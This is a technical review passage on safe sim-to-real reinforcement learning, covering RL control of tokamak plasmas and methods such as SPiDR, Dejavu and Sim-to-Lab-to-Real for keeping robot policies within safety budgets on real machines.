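*Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) changed the agent and training used in the original TCV method. The changes made the plasma's shape up to 65 percent more accurate in simulation and cut the time needed to learn a new task to a third or less. New experiments on TCV supported the simulated results. Adishchev and colleagues list reinforcement learning work for seven tokamaks, in simulation or on the real machine.

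In one of these projects, *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) used a simulator that also computes how heat spreads, which FGE omits. At first they started each episode at a random temperature and did not simulate the heating beams, so the plasma always cooled. On the real machine, the heating was stronger than in the discharge they had trained on. The policy held the centre of the plasma in place, but it drove the coils with 15 percent less total current, and the outer edge moved much closer to the wall.

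Subbotin and colleagues trained a second set of policies with temperature and density held constant within each episode but varied widely between episodes. These policies kept the plasma's edge within about 1.5 cm of its target, and changes in heating no longer visibly moved its centre. The simulator had modelled heat from the start, but the team's earlier training conditions had not included a plasma that stays hot.

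Xing and colleagues trained a policy to control the height of the plasma in EXL-50U, where more than a third of discharges had disrupted. Their simulator reconstructed a single past discharge, and training took 100,000 steps, equal to ten seconds of plasma at the controller's rate. The policy was then used for a fraction of a second in each of more than ten real discharges, and the existing controller ran the rest of each discharge. Both typically kept the plasma within 1 to 5 mm of its target, and the policy used less voltage. The tests were too short to show whether the policy would reduce disruptions.

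In one discharge, the policy stayed in control as the plasma current fell, and the plasma drifted and oscillated. Xing and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the model and the machine, which the fixed policy could not correct. They suggest re-estimating the machine's parameters during or between discharges, which would mean keeping a model up to date after training.

PACMAN (Prediction And Control using MAchiNe learning), a system from Princeton University and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, makes predictions while the plasma is running. It completed five experiments on a real fusion machine (gHale, 2026, *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion*). It made a decision every 20 milliseconds. In one experiment, it detected signs of an instability about 200 milliseconds ahead and adjusted the plasma in time to prevent it (Kowal, 2026, *Sztuczna inteligencja przejęła kontrolę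 nad plazmą. Ludzkość może spać spokojnie*).

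## A walking robot and a race car: when randomized training underestimates danger

Degrave and colleagues kept their plasma out of the states that the simulator got wrong, but people had to find those states and write them down. SPiDR (Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization), a method developed by As and colleagues, mainly at ETH Zurich, finds doubtful states automatically by comparing many simulators. They tested it on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged walking robot. SPiDR addresses the problem that a policy trained with domain randomization can stay within its safety budget across a whole range of simulators and then exceed that budget on the real machine.

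### A budget met only on average

Engineers who combine domain randomization with a CMDP usually ask the agent to solve this problem:

maximize E[J_ξ(π)] subject to E[C_ξ(π)] ≤ d

J, C and d are the expected reward, expected cost and budget, as before. The subscript ξ stands for the settings of one simulator, such as its floor friction, and E is the average over all the settings used in training.

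Suppose a walking robot trains on two equally likely floors, one with good grip and one slippery, with an expected-cost budget of 10. A fast gait has an expected cost of 2 on the floor with good grip and 14 on the slippery one. The average is 8, so the fast gait passes. But the real robot walks on one floor, and if that floor is slippery, the expected cost is 14 for every run. A slow gait has expected costs of 1 and 7, which are within the budget on both floors, but training will choose the fast gait if it earns more reward.

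Adding a penalty for uncertainty changes the result. A penalty of 6 brings the fast gait's average cost to 14, and a penalty of 3 brings the slow gait's to 7, so only the slow gait passes. Each penalty is half the difference between the gait's costs on the two floors, so the total equals its cost on the worse floor. SPiDR uses a penalty for the same purpose, but computes it from predicted motion instead of total costs.

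Averaging is not the only problem, because the simulators may all share an error. As and colleagues constructed a small example in which a robot makes a single choice. Either action leads to one of two end states. One end state pays a reward of 1 and charges a cost of 1 on every later step, and the other pays and charges nothing. With an error of 0.05, the probabilities of reaching the paying state are as follows:

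| Action | Every simulator | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Cautious | 0.50 | 0.55 |

With a discount of 0.99, the paying state costs 99 in total, so the bold action costs 0.55 × 99 = 54.45 in simulation. If the budget is also 54.45, the agent takes the bold action because it meets the budget and earns the most reward. In reality that action costs 59.4, which is over the budget. The cautious action would have met the budget, but no way of averaging over these simulators would have made the agent choose it. As and colleagues prove that the same failure can occur no matter how small the error is.

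### From model error to real cost

To find out how much extra cost such errors can cause, As and colleagues derived an upper limit on the real cost, their Lemma 4.1:

C_real(π) ≤ E[C_ξ(π)] + (γL / (1 − γ)) × E[D]

The first term on the right is the average simulated cost, which ordinary training already controls. The rest is the most that the simulators' errors can add.

D is the distance between the next state that a simulator predicts and the next state in reality. When the outcome is partly random, D is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance one would have to shift the simulated outcomes to match the real ones. D is averaged over the states and actions that the policy reaches in simulation, so a policy can lower its own limit by staying where the simulators are accurate.

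L is the most that the future cost can change when the state changes by one unit. When a safe path is only a few centimetres from a ledge, L is large, so a small error in the predicted position can cause a large error in the predicted future cost.

The factor γ / (1 − γ) accounts for errors accumulating over time. It is 9 for a discount of 0.9 and 99 for 0.99. Suppose the first step happens in the simulator and the rest happen in reality. The robot lands a distance D from where it would really have landed, which changes its future cost by at most L × D. Moving the second step into the simulator as well adds at most another L × D, and so on. Later costs count for less, so the total change is at most (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) × L × D, and the sum in brackets equals γ / (1 − γ).

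For example, if the simulated cost is 8, L is 2 and the average error is 0.02, the real cost is at most 8.36 with a discount of 0.9. With a discount of 0.99, it could be as high as 11.96, so a budget of 10 is no longer certain to hold. The same error has a larger effect because future costs count for more.

The choice of distance also matters. Tangri and Calliess give a similar limit, but they measure model error as a difference in probabilities, and their factor grows with the square of the time horizon. If the simulated and real probabilities differ by 1 percent at every step, the cost per step is at most 1 and the discount is 0.99, their limit allows 99 units of extra cost. The highest possible total is 100, so the limit rules out almost nothing. Under their measure, a landing spot that is wrong by a millimetre also counts as a completely different outcome, while under the Wasserstein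 distance it counts as a small error.

An engineer can't use either limit to determine whether a particular policy is safe, because computing D requires knowing how the real machine behaves. This is why As and colleagues needed a substitute for D that they could compute entirely in simulation.

### Measuring where the simulators disagree

Their substitute is the disagreement among randomized simulators. They start several simulators from the same state, apply the same action, and compare the predicted next states. The penalty is the variance of those predictions, added up over all the components of the state, such as joint angles and speeds:

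c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + λ v(s, a)

Here c is the ordinary cost of an action a in state s, v is the variance, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If four simulators predict speeds of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 after a gentle step, the variance is 0.005, and λ = 10 adds a penalty of 0.05 to the cost. If they predict 0.6, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.4 after a sharp turn, the predictions are spread four times as widely, but the variance is 0.08 and the penalty is 0.8, which is sixteen times as large.

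Training then works like this:

1. The program draws the settings of many simulators at random, as in ordinary domain randomization. For each one, it draws the settings of a further group of simulators, called the ensemble.
2. In each main simulator, the policy chooses an action, and the simulator returns the next state, the reward and the cost.
3. Every member of the ensemble predicts the next state for the same state and action.
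4. The program computes the variance of the ensemble's predictions, multiplies it by λ and adds the result to the cost.
5. The run continues from the main simulator's next state, and the program discards the ensemble's predictions.
6. An ordinary algorithm for CMDPs trains the policy on the recorded runs, using the raised costs.

Steps 3 and 4 are the only additions to ordinary randomized training. For the last step, As and colleagues used several existing algorithms. One of them, CRPO, checks the estimated cost before each update. The update lowers the cost if it is over the budget and raises the reward otherwise.

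Visiting a state where the simulators disagree therefore uses up the budget as if the robot had done something unsafe, and the policy learns to avoid such states or pass through them gently. In runs of the walking robot, the disagreement spiked when the robot stumbled or flipped. In a standard test where a cart balances a pole, it was highest when the pole was nearly upright and the push was strong, where a small error has the largest effect.

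The agent is still model-free, but its borrowed model now provides both the consequences of actions and an estimate of where they are uncertain. After training, the policy stays cautious in some states, but it cannot recompute the disagreement or find out whether the caution was necessary. A robot trained this way on the two floors would still walk slowly on a real floor with good grip.

As and colleagues tried ensembles of 1 to 128 members on three simulated walking and running tasks. An ensemble of one has no variance, so its penalty is zero. With eight or more members, the policy stayed within the budget on all three tasks, and adding members had little effect on the reward. Training with up to 32 members took only slightly longer than ordinary randomized training.

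### Trials on the two machines

The race car had to reach a goal while avoiding tyres placed as obstacles. The penalty for hitting a tyre equalled the car's kinetic energy, so hard crashes counted for more than light touches, and the penalty for leaving the rectangular arena was 1 per step. A motion-capture system tracked the car's position. As and colleagues trained five policies with each method, using different random starting points, and ran each policy five times on the real car.

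The walking robot was a Unitree Go1, which had to follow commands to move forwards, move sideways or turn. Its legs can hit each other even when no joint is beyond its limit, which can damage the robot or make it fall. The cost was therefore 1 for every step in which any joint entered the outermost quarter of its range. Each policy had ten trials, and all policies received the same command sequences.

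On both machines, policies trained with plain domain randomization met the budget in simulation but far exceeded it in reality, while SPiDR's policies stayed within it. When As and colleagues repeated the Go1 experiment with a different learning algorithm, they got the same result.

The extra caution did not reduce performance much on these tasks. On the car, SPiDR earned more reward than plain randomization, because the plain policies drove so fast that they often overshot the goal. On the Go1, both methods followed commands somewhat less well than in simulation, by about the same amount.

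As and colleagues tested two simpler ways to make training more cautious. First, they widened the randomized range of the car's throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to as much as 0.1–0.9, but the car still exceeded the budget in a simulated test. Second, they trained with a smaller budget than the real one. Training budgets of 7.5 and 0 both reduced the real car's costs, but not by enough. With a budget of 0, the algorithm could not find a policy that met the constraint even in simulation.

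A smaller budget has the same effect as adding an equal penalty everywhere. That penalty must be large to cover the dangerous moments, so it also discourages actions whose outcomes the simulators predict well. SPiDR instead concentrates the penalty where the simulators' predictions disagree.

The Go1 experiment clearly shows that the constraint on joint positions held, because the robot's own sensors measure those positions accurately. It is weaker evidence about falls and damage, which the constraint was meant to prevent, because a robot can enter the outer quarter of a joint's range without falling.

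### How large the penalty should be

If SPiDR's λ is too small, the policy exceeds the real budget, and if it is too large, the robot may do little or nothing. As and colleagues recommend recording the typical size of the variance in simulation and choosing a range of λ that makes the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost. They then start on the real machine with the largest value in the range and lower it step by step until the measured cost is close to the budget.

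On the car, the researchers compared λ = 0, 45, 55, 60 and 65, and 45 was enough for the car to meet the constraint while still reaching the goal well. The policies never trained on real data, but choosing among them took real trials, so "zero-shot" describes the first, most cautious deployment better than it does the final policy. That first deployment is safe only if the engineers guess a large enough λ from their general knowledge of the simulator.

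Two other groups have compared SPiDR with their own methods, using a modified simulator in place of the real world. Tangri and Calliess found that it stayed within the budget on three tasks but earned less reward than their method. They also had to tune its penalty separately for each task.

Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, used a task from Safety Gym in which a robot drives to a series of goals around hazard zones and loose vases. The budget was 10, and every method met it in training. They then moved the policies to new versions of the task with unfamiliar physics:

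| Training method | Cost after the move | Reward after the move |
|---|---|---|
| One simulator | 29.62 | 91.43 |
| Plain domain randomization | 35.92 | 83.17 |
| Worst-case training against sensor errors | 24.07 | 12.90 |
| SPiDR | 11.20 | 43.44 |
| Han and Feng's adaptive method | 8.86 | 49.59 |

SPiDR slightly exceeded the budget in a task where As and colleagues had reported that it complied. Plain randomization did worse than training in a single simulator, so varying the physics does not automatically make a policy safer. SPiDR gave up reward for safety, earning about half as much as plain randomization, and Han and Feng report that its robot sometimes avoided all risk by stopping completely.

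In the other task, a car adjusted its speed in traffic with a cost limit of 20. SPiDR's cost was 18.53, while plain randomization went slightly over the limit at 21.58. Plain randomization earned about 45 percent more reward, though rewards varied a lot between runs. When the physics differ only moderately from training, SPiDR may give up a good deal of performance for a small gain in safety.

With Han and Feng's own method, the robot keeps learning about its surroundings after deployment. An encoder network summarizes its recent experience as a short list of numbers describing the kind of environment it is probably in, and the policy takes those numbers as input. The agent also learns the whole range of possible future costs instead of only the average. At first, it judges actions by the highest-cost outcomes in that range, then gradually gives ordinary outcomes more weight as the description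 of the environment becomes more reliable. On the two floors, the robot could begin with the slow gait and speed up once it had evidence of good grip.

### What the guarantee assumes

As and colleagues proved that SPiDR is safe under certain assumptions, and the proof has two parts. In the first, the penalty is the largest distance between any of the simulators and reality. Any policy that meets the budget with this penalty also meets it in reality, which follows directly from the lemma. The second part connects that distance, which nobody can measure in advance, to the variance that SPiDR actually uses. It shows that, with high probability,

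largest D ≤ C₁v + C₂ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n

where n is the size of the ensemble, ε limits how far reality may differ from the mixture of all the simulators, and C₁ to C₄ are constants. The last two terms shrink as the ensemble grows, but C₂ε does not, because more copies of the same simulators contain no new information about reality.

This leftover term may not be small. C₂ is at least four thirds of the width of the state space, so if the space is 10 units wide and ε is 0.01, the term is at least 0.13. Multiplying by the lemma's factor of 99, with L = 1, gives at least 13 units of cost, which is more than the whole budget in the earlier example. The true error will often be much smaller, because the proof has to cover the worst possible system, but the variance alone does not bound it.

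λ can cover the leftover term only because of a further assumption, which is that the simulators' predictions always differ by at least some minimum amount. The variance then never reaches zero, and a large enough λ makes the penalty exceed everything on the right-hand side. How large it must be depends on ε, though, and simulation cannot reveal ε. So the proof shows that a safe λ exists, if any policy can still meet the budget with it, but does not tell engineers what it is.

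As and colleagues consider the minimum spread a mild assumption because many real systems are noisy. But the assumption requires the simulators' predictions to differ, and without noise in the simulators those predictions may be identical. Engineers can add noise to a simulator, but noise that is equally strong everywhere adds an equal penalty everywhere. That amounts to training with a smaller budget, which did not work on the real car.

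In the example of the bold and cautious actions, As and colleagues number the two end states 1 and 2, so the variance of the next state is about 0.2475 for the bold action and 0.25 for the cautious one. The penalty is therefore slightly larger for the cautious action, which is the safe one in reality. With λ = 10, the best policy that meets the budget in training takes the bold action about half the time, and its real cost is about 56.9, still over the budget of 54.45. At λ = 19.8, only the cautious action meets the budget, and at any higher λ no policy does. This variance comes from chance in the outcome, not from the simulators' error.

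The proof doesn't cover events that can happen in reality but have zero probability in every simulator, because they make the Kullback–Leibler divergence behind ε infinite. CAD2RL's glass door and the stuck coils on TCV were such cases. If all the simulators omit the same event, their predictions don't differ because of it, so SPiDR adds no extra caution there.

The experiments show that the penalty can help with physics that the ensemble leaves out. The simulated race car test included forces between tyre and ground that were missing from all the training simulators, and SPiDR was the only method that stayed within the budget. In As and colleagues' version of the Safety Gym task, the training simulators varied only motor strength, while the test also changed the robot's mass and damping. Their policy stayed within the budget there too.

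A likely explanation is that different errors tend to matter in the same places. A car that is cornering hard is sensitive to both its throttle setting and its tyres, so simulators that differ only in throttle already give different predictions there. As and colleagues also compared the penalty with the actual difference in cost between training and test on all six simulated tasks. The penalty was at least as large every time, though only barely in humanoid walking. These tests all changed the physics gradually, and none included a sudden new event, like a coil that stops responding.

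Tangri and Calliess object that the guarantee applies to the training procedure and does not certify a specific trained policy on a specific machine. Certifying a specific policy that way requires data from the real system.

### Training for the average and training for the worst

An older approach to the same problem is to train for the worst simulator instead of the average one. Applied to safety budgets, it gives a robust CMDP:

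maximize the lowest J_ξ(π) subject to the highest C_ξ(π) ≤ d

On the two floors, the fast gait's highest cost is 14 and the slow gait's is 7, so only the slow gait passes. The penalty gives the same result, and the condition is easier to interpret. If the real floor is one of the training floors, the real cost cannot exceed the highest simulated cost.

Robust CMDPs are harder to solve, however. The algorithm has to search for the worst simulator again whenever the policy changes, and the simulator that is worst for the reward may differ from the one that is worst for the cost. For example, a robot might walk slowest on thick carpet but fall most often on a wet floor. According to As and colleagues, few engineers use such methods in practice because they usually require large changes to training software. SPiDR was meant to give similar protection with a small change to ordinary randomized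 training.

On the Go1, As and colleagues compared SPiDR with RAMU, a robust method that gives more weight to bad outcomes when it estimates future rewards and costs. RAMU's policies followed the commands in 12 ± 4.8 percent of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR's policies completed every trial. We can't conclude much about robust training in general from this comparison, because RAMU trained in a single simulator with its default settings. As and colleagues think RAMU failed mainly because its training wasn't randomized, and they suggest combining the two methods. The two performed about equally well on the four simulated tasks from the benchmark that RAMU's developers had used.

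Han and Feng's table also illustrates a limit of worst-case training, which protects only against the kinds of trouble that the designers include. Their robust agent was trained for the worst sensor errors, but the new environments differed in their physics, and it exceeded the budget by a factor of more than two. It had also become so cautious that it earned the least reward of all.

Training on more hazards can also rule out useful policies. Suppose the robot also trains on ice, where the slow gait has a cost of 25. The gait's worst cost is now 25 and its average rises to 11, so it fails both tests. Standing still may be the only policy left within the budget. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) describes the same problem for domain randomization in general. A range that is too broad can include situations that no policy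 can handle, which makes training less stable and the result worse.

Some theoretical evidence suggests that training for the worst case gives up performance unnecessarily. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) analyses systems whose next state is a linear function of the current state and action, with a penalty that grows with the square of the deviation from a target. An engineer collects N measurements of the real system, identifies the models that fit them, and trains on those models. With a well-chosen range, randomization approaches the best possible controller as fast as any method can. For training against the worst model, the best known bound on the gap to that controller also shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but it is larger, and the researchers suspect that the difference is a lasting effect of the method's caution. Their analysis has no safety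 budget, so it compares the two approaches only on performance.

*Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* starts with an agent in a controlled environment, trains it to withstand changes in the dynamics, and then proves, under further assumptions, that it remains safe in a new environment. Earlier guarantees of this kind required the dynamics that matter for safety to be the same in both environments.

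### When theory predicts that randomization will transfer

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) tried to explain why domain randomization works as well as it does. They treated the simulator as a set of possible worlds and assumed that the real world is one of them. Each training run places the agent in a random world from the set without telling it which one. They asked how much less reward the best policy for this setup would earn in the real world than a policy designed for the real world from the start.

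Over a run of H steps with a reward of at most 1 per step, the loss can't exceed H, but Chen and colleagues proved that it grows much more slowly than H. If the set is finite and any two worlds differ clearly for at least one action, the loss grows no faster than the cube of the logarithm of H. In less favourable cases it grows roughly with the square root of H. Leaving constants aside, a square-root loss is about 100 over 10,000 steps, or 1 percent of the maximum, and about 1,000 over a million steps, or 0.1 percent.

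The loss stays small because the agent can work out which world it is in. It tries a few actions, sees what happens, and then behaves as if it had trained there. This requires memory of past steps. Without it, the agent must respond to a given observation the same way in every world, even if the right response differs. Han and Feng show that if the best actions in two worlds differ by some amount of reward, a policy that cannot tell the worlds apart must lose at least half that amount in one of them. This explanation does not cover CAD2RL, which chose its direction from a single picture, or the policy on TCV, which had no memory of earlier readings. SPiDR's analysis also considers only policies without memory, for simplicity, though As and colleagues say it extends to policies with memory.

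Chen and colleagues' result also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other within a limited number of steps on average. They prove that without this condition the loss can grow in proportion to H, which is as bad as possible. This is the most important condition for safety. A robot that slips can stand up and adjust to the slippery floor, but a drone that breaks its propellers cannot use what it learned. The theory therefore explains transfer best in tasks where the agent can easily recover from mistakes. It also covers only reward, so a policy with a very small loss may still exceed a safety budget.

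The limit also depends on the number of possible worlds, M. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) gives a tighter version for clearly different worlds, M³ log(MH). Going from 2 worlds to 20 raises this limit more than a thousandfold. A very wide set of worlds is more likely to include the real one, but it weakens the guarantee.

Fickinger and colleagues propose narrowing the set with recorded data from the real system. An engineer finds the distribution of simulator settings that makes the recorded movements most likely, rather than choosing the range by hand, and trains on that distribution. They prove that this distribution converges to the true settings as the data grow. The proof again assumes that some settings match reality exactly, and that every recorded movement has at least some minimum probability in the fitted mixture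 of simulators.

This approach could conflict with SPiDR, because the simulators agree more as the fitted range narrows, which shrinks SPiDR's penalty. A smaller penalty is appropriate if one of the simulators is accurate. But if they all leave out the same effect, the data will still narrow the range towards the best of the wrong simulators, and the policy will lose most of its caution while the error remains.

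## Checking a simulator-trained policy before it acts

SPiDR's guarantee applies to its training procedure and does not establish whether a particular trained policy is safe on a particular machine. Training is partly random, so two runs of the same method can produce policies that behave differently. Engineers could find out by running the new policy on the real machine, but that risks deploying an unsafe policy.

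Dejavu, a method from Tangri and Calliess of the University of Oxford, estimates a simulator-trained policy's real cost before the policy acts on the real system. It applies where a safe policy, the baseline, already runs on that system. Engineers train a replacement, the candidate, in a simulator, and Dejavu estimates the candidate's cost from recordings of the baseline. If the estimate is low enough, the candidate becomes the new baseline, and the process can start again.

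### Estimating one policy's cost from another's records

The estimate relies on importance weighting, which counts each recorded outcome more or less heavily depending on how likely the candidate was to make the same choices. The weight of an action a in state s is

ρ(s, a) = π̃(a | s) / π(a | s)

where π is the baseline, π̃ is the candidate, and each term is the probability that the policy chooses a in s.

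Suppose a walking robot's baseline policy takes a long step 20 percent of the time and a short step otherwise, while the candidate would take a long step 30 percent of the time. Each step is weighted by the candidate's probability of taking it divided by the baseline's, which gives 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5 for a long step and 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875 for a short one. In 1,000 steps recorded on a real floor, the baseline stumbled on 20 of its 200 long steps and 8 of its 800 short ones, a rate of 2.8 percent. The candidate's estimated stumble rate is (20 × 1.5 + 8 × 0.875) / 1,000 = 3.7 percent. Because the data come from a real floor, simulator errors don't affect this estimate.

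Over a longer run, each cost is multiplied by the weights of all the actions that led up to it:

X = ρ₀c₀ + γρ₀ρ₁c₁ + γ²ρ₀ρ₁ρ₂c₂ + …

Here c₀, c₁ and so on are the recorded costs, and γ is the discount. The average of X over the baseline's runs equals the candidate's expected cost. But the weights multiply, so ten long steps in a row have a combined weight of about 58, and a few unusual runs could dominate the estimate. Dejavu therefore caps the combined weight, at about 2.72 in the experiments.

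Some earlier algorithms cap the weight of each action separately, often at 1. In the example, that would reduce the weight of a long step from 1.5 to 1 and the estimated cost to 0.027. The candidate would look slightly safer than the baseline, even though it stumbles more. Capping only the product lets weights above and below 1 offset each other before the cap applies.

### A test that engineers can check at any time

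An estimate of a policy's risk from a limited number of runs may be too low by chance. An ordinary statistical test accounts for this only if the number of runs is fixed in advance. If engineers check the result after every batch and stop as soon as it looks good, an unsafe policy gets many chances to pass.

Dejavu's test stays valid however often they check. It works like a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the candidate's average cost is below the limit. After each recorded run, the capital changes as follows:

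new capital = old capital × [1 + λ(m − Y)]

Y is the run's weighted cost, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and m is the cost limit on the same scale. λ is the size of the bet, which the gambler must choose before seeing the run. If the candidate's true average cost is at or above the limit, the gambler has no advantage, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.025, the candidate passes when the capital reaches 40.

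For example, with m = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, a run without cost multiplies the capital by 1.05, and a run with cost Y = 0.3 multiplies it by 0.9. A candidate that never incurred a cost would pass after 76 runs. If one run in six had Y = 0.3 and the rest had no cost, the candidate would need about 160 runs.

### One allowance for endless updates

A system that keeps improving will run many such tests, and each one adds a chance of deploying an unsafe policy. At 0.05 per test, the sum reaches 1 after 20 tests, and the guarantee no longer means anything. Dejavu starts from a single allowance α for the system's whole lifetime. In the simplest schedule, test number k, counting from zero, receives

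α / ((k + 1)(k + 2))

These shares add up to exactly α however many tests follow. With α = 0.05, the first three tests receive 0.025, 0.0083 and 0.0042. A smaller share makes a test harder to pass, but the data needed grows only with the logarithm of the inverse of the share, so the hundredth test needs a little over three times as much as the first.

Dejavu improves on this schedule in two ways. When a candidate fails, Dejavu tests the next one on the same recordings, and the baseline makes more recordings only if needed. This is valid because the candidates learned in the simulator and never saw the recordings. When a candidate passes, its test's share goes to the next test instead of being lost. The share can be reused because, if the candidate was safe, the test caused no failure. If it was unsafe, the lifetime guarantee has already failed, and later tests cannot make it fail again.

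Dejavu also holds back part of each new share in case several candidates fail in a row. The table shows the shares for α = 0.05 when every candidate passes.

| Test | Simplest schedule | Dejavu |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0250 | 0.0125 |
| Second | 0.0083 | 0.0181 |
| Third | 0.0042 | 0.0212 |
| Fourth | 0.0025 | 0.0232 |
| Long run | approaches 0 | approaches 0.032 |

Dejavu's first test is stricter than the simple test, but its later tests become easier to pass. After a failure, the next share is smaller than under the simplest schedule, and the saving comes from reusing the recordings.

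### Results on three benchmarks

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three simulated tasks, using a second, altered simulator in place of the real world. In HalfCheetahVelocity, a two-legged runner must go fast without exceeding a speed limit. In PointGoal, a robot must reach a goal without entering hazard zones. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a small grid and should avoid icy tiles. Each step in violation has a cost of 1. The total allowance for error was 0.10, including 0.025 for the chance that the first baseline was unsafe.

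| Task | Cost limit | How "reality" differed from the simulator | "Real" steps used |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 5 | Motor gain 10–30% higher, damping up to 20% lower | 9.57 million |
| PointGoal | 8 | Motor gain 10–30% higher, damping 10–35% lower, commands one step late | 8.65 million |
| IcyLake | 1.4 | Moves succeeded 30–40% of the time instead of 50% | 0.80 million |

Over 20 training runs per task, Dejavu kept unsafe deployments within its allowance on all three tasks. SPiDR and high-confidence policy improvement (HCPI) also stayed safe but earned less reward. Like Dejavu, HCPI tests candidates on a baseline's recordings, but it has no simulator, so it uses a fifth of the recordings to train the candidate. HCPI barely improved on its starting policy. Constrained policy optimization, which learned directly in "reality", earned the most reward but often deployed policies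 that exceeded the limit.

Collecting 9.57 million real steps would take about 53 hours at 50 steps a second. Much of this data is needed because of the test itself. In HalfCheetahVelocity, the weighted cost of one run could in principle reach 272, while the limit was 5, so even a run with no cost raises the test's capital by less than 1 percent. A candidate that never incurred a cost would still need at least 420 runs of 1,000 steps to pass the first test.

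### What a poor simulator changes

Tangri and Calliess claim that the simulator's quality affects how much real data Dejavu needs but not whether its guarantee holds. Simulator errors can lead to worse candidates, but they cannot make an unsafe candidate look safe because the test uses only the baseline's real recordings and the two policies' action probabilities.

The amount of data needed depends on the slack, or how far the candidate's real cost falls below the limit. When costs vary a lot between runs, halving the slack roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. If the simulator underestimates costs, a candidate that just meets the limit in training will exceed it in reality. Its slack is then negative, and it can pass only by the kind of luck that the allowance covers. With a very poor simulator, nearly every candidate fails and the baseline stays in place, so the system remains safe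 but the recordings do not improve it.

Unlike the drone and the plasma controller, which depended on their simulators for safety, Dejavu needs its simulator only for proposals and relies on the baseline's real experience for protection.

### What the guarantee requires

The first condition is a safe baseline, which Dejavu cannot supply, so it helps with every deployment except the first. Engineers can verify a baseline by running it on the real system, but that run is itself a first deployment. For the two robot tasks, Tangri and Calliess trained the first policy in the simulator under much stricter cost limits. They then chose among versions by testing them in the harshest form of "reality", which a team with a new robot could not do safely.

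The baseline must also sometimes take every action the candidate might take. A conventional controller that always gives the same response to the same reading provides no information about other responses, so engineers would have to add some randomness to it.

Training penalizes the candidate for differing from the baseline, to keep the weights below the cap. This limits how much one update can change the policy. If no weight exceeds 2.72, no accident can be more than 2.72 times as likely under the candidate as under the baseline. Larger improvements have to come from many small updates. Long tasks make each update smaller, because small differences between the two policies multiply at every step.

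In the experiments, some weights exceeded the cap. Capping them removes part of the cost, so the estimate is too low and the policy looks safer than it is. The proof assumes that no weight is lost to capping, but the average share left was 0.80 in HalfCheetahVelocity, 0.92 in PointGoal and 0.98 in IcyLake. If 20 percent were missing at every step in HalfCheetahVelocity, the estimate could in the worst case miss 20 units of cost, four times the limit. The true error was probably far smaller, since separate test runs showed that the deployed policies were within the allowance. The proof did not strictly cover these experiments, but their good results are evidence that the method tolerates some violation of its assumptions.

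Engineers also may not use the current baseline's recordings or test results to design the next candidate. For example, they can't correct the simulator with those recordings and then test the resulting policy on the same recordings.

Finally, the guarantee assumes that the real environment does not change, with every run starting from the same range of conditions and following the same physics. Motors wear and floors get wet, so a certificate based on last month's recordings may no longer apply. Tangri and Calliess list changing environments as future work, along with systems that run continuously without resetting.

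### A realistic rehearsal and a backup policy

Dejavu checks one policy in one place. In *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, Hsu, Ren and colleagues wanted a guarantee for places the robot has never seen. They added a stage between the simulator and the real world, called the Lab, which is meant to be realistic but controlled, like a test track for cars. Their robot had to travel through furnished rooms to a target using an ordinary colour camera.

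The robot has two policies. The performance policy heads for the target, and the backup policy only avoids collisions. A third network, the safety critic, decides which of them acts. It learns a value for each action from this rule:

Q(o_t, a_t) = (1 − γ) g(s_t) + γ max{ g(s_t), min Q(o_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) }

Here o is what the robot observes, and g is the negative of its distance to the nearest obstacle, so g reaches 0 on contact. The minimum is over the next actions. As γ rises towards 1 during training, Q approaches the negative of the robot's smallest future distance from any obstacle if it takes this action and then acts as safely as possible.

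For example, a robot may be 60 cm from a stool, but if it turns towards the stool now, it will come within 5 cm even with the best later steering. The action's value is therefore −0.05. With a threshold of −0.10, the backup policy takes over because the robot would come closer than 10 cm. The critic learns from near misses as well as collisions, while the critics in two earlier methods learned only from whether a collision had happened. This method had 4 to 77 percent fewer safety violations during Lab training than those two, depending on the setting.

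The safety critic stays on the robot after deployment, so the robot can still check an action before taking it. The critic predicts one number about the future rather than the next state, so it is not a world model.

Training first in a varied simulator prepares the backup policy to protect the robot in the Lab. When Hsu and colleagues skipped that stage, violations in the Lab rose by 11 to 65 percent across three settings.

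### A guarantee for rooms the robot has not seen

The Lab stage also produces the statistical guarantee. Instead of a single policy, Hsu and colleagues trained a whole distribution of policies, which take different routes around obstacles. The robot draws one at random for each run. If the Lab contains N rooms drawn at random from some population of rooms, then with probability 1 − δ,

success in new rooms ≥ success in the Lab rooms − √[(KL + ln(2√N / δ)) / 2N]

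KL measures how far Lab training has shifted the distribution of policies from the one learned in the first simulator. A large shift weakens the guarantee because the policies may have adapted to these particular rooms. With δ = 0.01 and no shift, the last term is about 0.20 for 100 rooms and 0.07 for 1,000. The method therefore needs hundreds of rooms, more than a university laboratory can furnish, and the team simulated the Lab too, using realistic room layouts.

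With 1,000 simulated Lab rooms, the guaranteed rate was 70.1 percent for reaching the target safely and 70.8 percent for avoiding collisions. For policies without a backup, the guaranteed success rate was only 29.7 percent.

The team then ran a four-legged robot in ten real indoor locations at Princeton University, three times in each. It reached the target in 23 of the 30 runs and avoided collisions in 26. The best earlier method they tested reached the target in 20 runs, and the policies without a backup reached it in 13. In one location, the backup policy kept steering the robot away from a group of desks, and the robot failed to reach the target in all three runs. With a less cautious threshold, the robot got through.

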